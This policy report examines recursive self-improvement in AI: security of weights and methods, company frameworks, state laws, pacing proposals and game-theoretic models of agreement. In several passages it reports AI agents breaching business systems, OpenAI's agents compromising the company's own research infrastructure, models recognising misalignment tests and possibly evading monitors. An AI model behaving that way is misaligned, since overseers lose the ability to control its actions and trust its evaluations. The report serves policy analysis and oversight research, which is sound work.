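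A limit on outgoing data is easier to impose on a research cluster than on a commercial product. A service that sends its users a trillion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, sends out about four terabytes of text, and an intruder could try to hide weights in it. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs come from a particular set of weights. Its stated purpose is to detect attackers who have tampered with a model, but such a check would also make it harder to replace genuine answers with stolen data. While building the prototype, the company began signing all model outputs in its internal traffic, which revealed one rare, harmless fault.

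The limit of one gigabyte a day does almost nothing to protect research methods. It allows about 12 kilobytes a second, so a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method could leave in under a second. The limit also doesn't stop someone from physically removing a storage drive, so the higher levels also need guards and searches.

### Suppliers, insiders and the October intrusion

A company with well-protected weights still depends on other companies' software and hardware. Anthropic's plans include scanning outside software for known flaws, requiring a record of where each package came from, and buying employees' computers directly from vetted manufacturers.

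In October 2026, researchers at the security start-up Cathedral showed that intruders can enter an AI company's systems through its suppliers' software. By their account, their AI agents got into Anthropic's business systems this way in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, which exposed some customers' contact and account details but no model weights, source code or conversations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

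Anthropic says the separation between its business systems and its models held. That is a success for compartmentalisation, but it doesn't show whether the defences around the weights would withstand an attack, because there is no public evidence that the agents attacked them. The internal messages may matter more for research methods, because some of Anthropic's Slack messages contain information about its research. Neither side has reported that the agents obtained any methods. Within weeks, OpenAI hired Cathedral's researchers to attack OpenAI's systems using OpenAI's models, according to its 2 November announcement.

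Technical controls also do little to stop people from revealing information in conversation, deliberately or by accident. An employee who mentions a result at a conference can reveal more than an intruder in the payroll system. The workshop experts rated spying on staff, and weaknesses in a company's own personnel and procedures, as highly feasible for attackers at every level, though these ratings are the informed opinions of only 20 people.

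### How companies tie security to automated research

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets a threshold for automated AI research. The company would cross it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. A doubling in the speed of AI progress would also cross the threshold if automation was plausibly a large part of the cause and progress looked set to accelerate further.

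METR's October estimate of a 1.9-fold acceleration is close to that doubling, but its measure and baseline may differ from the policy's, so it does not show whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic considers full automation or a dramatic acceleration plausible as soon as early 2027.

Beyond the threshold, Anthropic recommends that every leading developer reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". It wants protection even from malicious insiders with the highest access, including the chief executive. But it does not commit to meeting this standard unilaterally. Anthropic itself plans to finish its experimental security projects, have central records of all critical development work by January 2027, and use AI to search those records for suspicious behaviour.

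Level 4 may also fall short of the policy's goal. Anthropic wants developers to show that stolen weights would not help teams cause a catastrophe, even teams backed by top-tier states. On RAND's scale, stopping a top-priority operation by such a state requires level 5, and a system that can automate AI research seems a likely target for that kind of operation.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model is "High" if it helps each researcher about as much as a capable mid-career engineer would, and "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model at either level, and also during development if the model is Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis of that version, finds the security controls too vague to evaluate and notes that OpenAI had not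 said how it would respond to Critical models.

So far, OpenAI has imposed its strictest controls because of hacking ability, not research automation. It introduced them in August because it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It also announced that it would revise the framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026, has separate risk tiers for hacking, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, but none for automated research.

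Google DeepMind's 2025 framework most directly linked security to a model's ability to do AI research. Clymer and colleagues quote it as warning of the "unsafe attainment or proliferation of other powerful AI models". It recommended roughly RAND level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and level 4 for those that can automate it. This gives a developer an earlier warning than Anthropic's single threshold because the first increase in security comes before full automation.

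### What secrecy costs

Strict security slows research. In August, many of OpenAI's Astra experiments had to wait until their environments met the new requirements. Amelia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, said that people could not proceed with that work for "as long as it takes to get there", according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect protecting insights to hurt productivity more than protecting weights, because protecting what people know means restricting their daily work.

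Secrecy also makes a company's safety claims harder to check, as with the METR evidence that Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. If a model crosses the automated-research threshold and the public risk report has significant redactions, an outside reviewer must receive a nearly complete version. The reviewer may publish disagreements and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. At least 200 employees also see the full report. Each additional reader makes it harder to hide a problem but also makes leaks slightly more likely.

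Compartmentalizing research can also concentrate power inside a company. If most employees see only their own part of the work, few can notice a leader misusing the most capable model, which is a good reason to apply insider controls to the chief executive too. Central monitoring helps only if the people being monitored cannot switch it off, and its records become a valuable target because they describe the whole research process in one place.

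Lost time is the hardest thing for companies to make up later. In 2025 Clymer and colleagues estimated that most of the safety practices they considered need more than two years of preparation, and that defending software against the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. The level 5 standard aims to keep that level of security achievable by 2028 or 2029, but this requires companies to start on the slowest parts now, and automated research could arrive well before those dates.

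A developer in that position could hold back its research until the defences are ready. Anthropic has promised to delay development and deployment if it has such a model, lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, and a theft of its weights could end that lead.

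## Which rules and agreements have been proposed?

A company that slows down alone may lose its lead, so most proposals try to bind several developers at once. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists from different countries, proposed a red line under which no AI system could improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what counts as meaningful approval.

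### What counts as approval

The red line forbids very little if it is read loosely, because signing off a research budget would count as approving whatever upgrades the agents make with it, and installing new chips would count as assisting. A strict reading requires a person to approve every upgrade. If agents propose 500 upgrades a day, a reviewer working eight hours has less than a minute for each.

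More time would not necessarily help. Conitzer (2026) warns in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people may stop understanding the process but let it continue because the AI argues that it is safe. Conitzer compares them to a judge who has to decide on bail after an opaque AI system has labelled the defendant high-risk. If experienced judges already defer to a fairly simple system on a familiar question, people will find it much harder to overrule a superhuman AI's judgment of an even more capable successor.

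In October 2026 Conitzer took part in a working group that tried to list the conditions for going ahead with recursive self-improvement. The suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to deeply understanding how to align far more advanced systems. Conitzer thinks they varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind. Some imagined a stronger version of today's AI, others an AI that runs factories and builds new ones, and others an AI whose way of thinking people could not follow. Better cybersecurity matters most for the mildest of these outcomes. In the last, people could not meaningfully approve the AI's plans because they could not follow its thinking.

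A workable red line would have to state which upgrades need approval, what evidence the approver must see, and who can refuse approval. It would also need a stricter rule for changes to the mechanism the system uses to improve itself, because each such change affects every later upgrade.

### Four minimum recommendations

Clymer and colleagues proposed four safeguards in 2025:

1. Developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even when AI does much of the work.
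2. They should have robust tools to detect agents that seriously misuse computing power, for example by starting an unauthorised training run.
3. They should quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that arise from AI-accelerated research, including risks from models used only inside the company.
4. They should be able to stop both people and AI systems from stealing their critical software.

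Understanding and detection should be in place by the first threshold, when agents automate most of a company's research and engineering. Disclosure and security can wait until the second, when agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities with few resources.

Agents automate most of the work, by the paper's definition, once a company would lose more productivity by giving them up than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. If output is proportional to staff, agents have to double output to meet this definition. Anthropic has probably reached that point. METR measured a 1.9-fold acceleration in benchmark progress, but its baseline period already included some AI help, and Anthropic's staff estimate a much larger gain in their own work.

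Companies have only partly met the recommendation on understanding. People at Anthropic still set the direction of research, but AI does much of the code review. Clymer and colleagues advise against relying on AI to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust the AI. Anthropic also has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, in which models practise tasks for rewards. It has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

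There has been more progress on detecting misuse. Anthropic checks agents' actions before they take effect and has begun to measure how it uses its computing power. In one week of July 2026, safety work used 6% of Anthropic's compute for AI research and development, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). But in the same month, OpenAI's agents compromised the company's own research infrastructure, so OpenAI's tools were not robust.

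Disclosure is still mostly voluntary. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by companies on how much of their research they have automated, how much compute goes to AI-directed experiments, or how much of the improvement in models comes from AI's ideas.

Of the measures Clymer and colleagues recommend, security is the furthest from being met, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI claims it can stop the most capable state attackers. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic has moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, partly to improve weight security.

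### Laws on the books

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protects whistleblowers. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the law lets companies design their own safety practices because they have most of the technical expertise, but it makes them disclose the evidence and gives government bodies the power to check it. Legislators weakened the checking before the bill passed. They dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and raised the revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025).

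SB 53 partly covers models used only inside a company. Large developers must address catastrophic risks from internal use in their frameworks and regularly send summaries of their assessments to the state's emergency services office. But each company chooses its own standard. The theft of model weights also counts as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured as a result, so theft alone would not trigger a report, even if the model could improve itself.

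Another gap arises because the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. A company that has trained any model above that threshold remains a frontier developer, but duties that apply to each frontier model don't cover its models below it. Recursive self-improvement would widen this gap, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute.

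New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). A company could replace its models several times between annual audits, so auditors would need to examine how it approves upgrades as well as the models it has at the time of the audit.

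The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. However, it exempts research and development done before a model goes on the market. These duties may therefore not apply to a model that a company never sells and uses only to build successors.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the US transparency rules enacted so far do not focus on signs of progress in automated research.

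### Promises and bills

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 is voluntary. Under it, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The accord may bring in auditors a year before Illinois does, but a company that misses the deadline would not be breaking the law.

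Several bills would go further, but none has passed. The Frontier Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July, would let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss just made the case for export controls*. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently outlaw AI that exceeds human abilities. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026).

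California's government made the most detailed proposal on recursive self-improvement in its November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Wiblin describes its main parts in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Companies would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share that goes to AI systems doing AI research. If the state judged the risk unacceptable, it could cap that share. Companies would also have to report any loss of control, usually within two days, even if no one was hurt. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state could order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, and the developer could challenge the order in court afterwards.

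Capping the share of compute that a company may use for automated research does not cap the total amount of that research. If the cap is 20% and the company doubles the size of its data centres, it can do twice as much. Wiblin adds that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies cannot avoid by relabelling their work.

The law could also come too late. By default, a California law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, but Wiblin thinks full recursive self-improvement might be possible by the summer of 2027. Legislators could make the law effective at once with a two-thirds majority in both houses, or pass it sooner in a special session. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has welcomed much of the plan but did not mention the cap.

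### Slowing the rounds

In June 2026 Anthropic said the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development, but it did not promise to pause alone. It argued that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* calls this an extremely complex form of arms control.

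Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since proposed three steps for pacing AI development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each company would first give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, their governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needs to pace frontier AI development.

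On 30 November Amodei outlined possible legislation. One measure would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait, which exempts work on alignment and security.

If each model takes *d* days to develop and the company then waits *w* days before using it to build the next, it can complete 365 / (*d* + *w*) rounds a year:

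| Days to develop each model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

A long wait slows development most when development is fast, which is when evaluators most need the time. With a 90-day wait, a company could complete at most about four rounds a year, however fast its AI worked. The rule would not limit how much each round improves the model. The company could also keep using the previous model for research during the wait, so the real slowdown would be smaller than these figures suggest.

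### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limiting capability instead of time. The measure, set out in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, is how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Suppose the model reads a text of *N* tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns probability *p*ᵢ to each token that actually comes next. Then

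log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

A lower value means better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, which means it gave the correct token an average probability of 37% (the geometric mean, e^−0.99). GPT-4 scored about 0.91, or 40%. A model at about 0.76, or 47%, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

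Developers would agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They might meet that condition by developing a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning, and would then set the next limit. One advantage during recursive self-improvement is that the measurements work the same way however much of the research AI has done. Pachocki thinks AI could produce many advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too quickly for alignment work to keep up.

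Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic, where he is chief science officer. He welcomed the proposal but described three drawbacks. The main one is that perplexity ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. IT之家 gives the figures he used for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from a version of Epoch AI's index that Anthropic uses internally:

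| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the most capable of the four models. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes the same weakness over a longer period. OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a limit on them would have missed most of the progress in that time.

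Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, for instance by changing the training so that the score gets worse but the finished model does not. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment because flawed rewards can teach bad behaviour. Anthropic's larger recent models scored better on automated tests for misalignment than its smaller ones, which fits his view, although models increasingly recognise such tests.

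OpenAI had already acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. Its published scores come from its own private code, which no competitor can use as a test. The companies therefore disagree more about what to measure than about whether to have limits. Kaplan would also measure the finished model's abilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Evasion is the most relevant to security guarantees, because a model may become able to defeat its monitor without improving much at anything else.

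### Preparing before anyone agrees on a limit

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* addresses the lack of agreement on which signals should lead to closer monitoring, coordinated action or a pause. It is working with developers, evaluators and government bodies to define risk thresholds and decide who should respond when a system reaches one. It also plans to write guidance on managing the risks.

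Sarma and colleagues at RAND look for policy options that would perform well whether AI research speeds up a little or a lot. Closing the gaps they identify in company reporting would be a natural first step, because governments need those figures in either case. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues similarly look for measures that would have few downsides if automated research turns out to be harmless and that do not penalise cautious laboratories. If pacing becomes necessary, they would have companies move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also recommend a budget of at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests AI models.

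The 24 US specialists surveyed for RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* doubted that legal measures would work, and they became more sceptical over three rounds of questions about 11 kinds of measure. The survey took place in early 2025, before the incidents that led California to act.

### When a rival faces the same choice

Conitzer models the decision to start recursive self-improvement as a game between two players, who could be companies or countries. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1, but each process, whoever starts it, causes expected damage *r* to both players. If the damage from two processes adds up, a player gets 1 − 2*r* when both start, 1 − *r* when only it starts, −*r* when only the other starts, and 0 when neither does.

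With *r* = 3/4 the payoffs are as follows, with A's first:

| | B starts | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A refrains** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A does better by starting too, since −1/2 is better than −3/4. If B refrains, A still does better by starting, since 1/4 is better than 0. The same is true for B, so they are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where both start and each gets −1/2, although both would have preferred that neither had started.

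Starting always changes a player's own payoff by 1 − *r*, so a self-interested player starts if *r* is below 1. If both start, each is worse off than if neither had when 1 − 2*r* is negative, which happens when *r* is above 1/2. The dilemma therefore exists only when *r* is between 1/2 and 1. At *r* = 1/4 both players gain from starting, and at *r* = 3/2 even a self-interested player does better by not starting.

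An agreement in the dilemma needs a penalty for cheating. At *r* = 3/4, a player gains 1/4 by cheating. If inspectors detect cheating with probability *q* and the penalty is *F*, the agreement holds when *qF* exceeds 1/4. With a penalty of 1/2, inspectors have to catch more than half of all cheating. If they catch only a tenth, the penalty has to exceed 2.5.

Conitzer then assumes that two processes together do no more damage than one. At *r* = 3/2, a player who starts gets −1/2 whatever the other does. A player who refrains gets 0 if the other also refrains and −3/2 if the other starts. Now it is stable for both players to refrain, but also for both to start, because one player refraining alone doesn't prevent the damage. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone, but each may as well do so if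 the other is going to.

In this version an agreement needs confidence more than punishment. If a player thinks the other will refrain with probability *p*, refraining is better when

−(3/2)(1 − *p*) > −1/2

This requires *p* to be above 2/3. If five rivals could each cause the same damage alone, and they decided independently, each would have to refrain with a probability of about 92%. Agreements therefore become harder to sustain as more rivals gain this capability.

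Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions. The risk of theft plausibly grows with each laboratory that builds such a system, since each is another place to steal one from. The risk that a widely used alignment method fails may not grow this way, because the same flaw would affect every system built with it.

In the model, both players have the same *r*, but real companies disagree about it. A company that believes *r* is 1/4 would see an agreement not to start as a loss even if its rivals kept their promises. Better evidence about the danger could therefore help an agreement as much as better inspections. Conitzer also notes that starting may not be a single clear decision in practice, although people could make it one by defining a red line.

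### Checking that others comply

A promise that nobody can check does little to raise *p*. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's six-week delay, because they never saw the original date and won't see the training start. The 14-day rule has the same problem, because Anthropic decides which work is exempt as safety research.

Embedded evaluators could check both if they are independent. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors face soft pressure to stay on good terms with the laboratories, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. California's proposals include licensing auditors and possibly having state officials assign them to companies. The state has already passed two laws creating a registry of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, according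 to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

An outside observer may be able to see that a large data centre exists, but not whether it is serving customers or training a successor model. Countries that distrust each other are also unlikely to accept each other's inspectors inside their laboratories. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* therefore recommends developing technical means of verification, including hardware test sites and a fully verifiable data centre.

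### Objections

Rules can protect leading companies from competition. Blaze Media's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than newcomers. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 4% of revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million and 0.1% for one with $20 billion. SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting smaller companies from its heaviest duties, but a small company could still build or steal a dangerous system. A common ceiling on capability would instead help other companies catch up, because the leaders would have to stop when they reached it.

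Slowing down also delays benefits such as new medicines, which is one reason Amodei gives for rejecting a full pause. How much is delayed depends on what a rule restricts. If a company has to wait before using a model to build its successor, customers can still use that model in the meantime, whereas a ban on training would delay everything that later models could do. Casar and Sanders think the danger justifies a ban. Zvi argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's standards are still woefully inadequate, and that by racing to the frontier the company encourages others to race as well.

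The hardest objection to answer is that rules will not bind rivals in other countries, so a US law could slow American companies while Chinese ones continued. In response, Amodei proposes combining pacing with restrictions on chip exports and stronger protection against theft and distillation. Some evidence suggests that chips do constrain Chinese developers. According to Transformer, Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese developer DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a frontier model and could get only 16,000. This shortage gives American companies some room to slow down, but the same article reports that another Chinese developer probably trained a strong model on Nvidia chips that it had smuggled in or used remotely.
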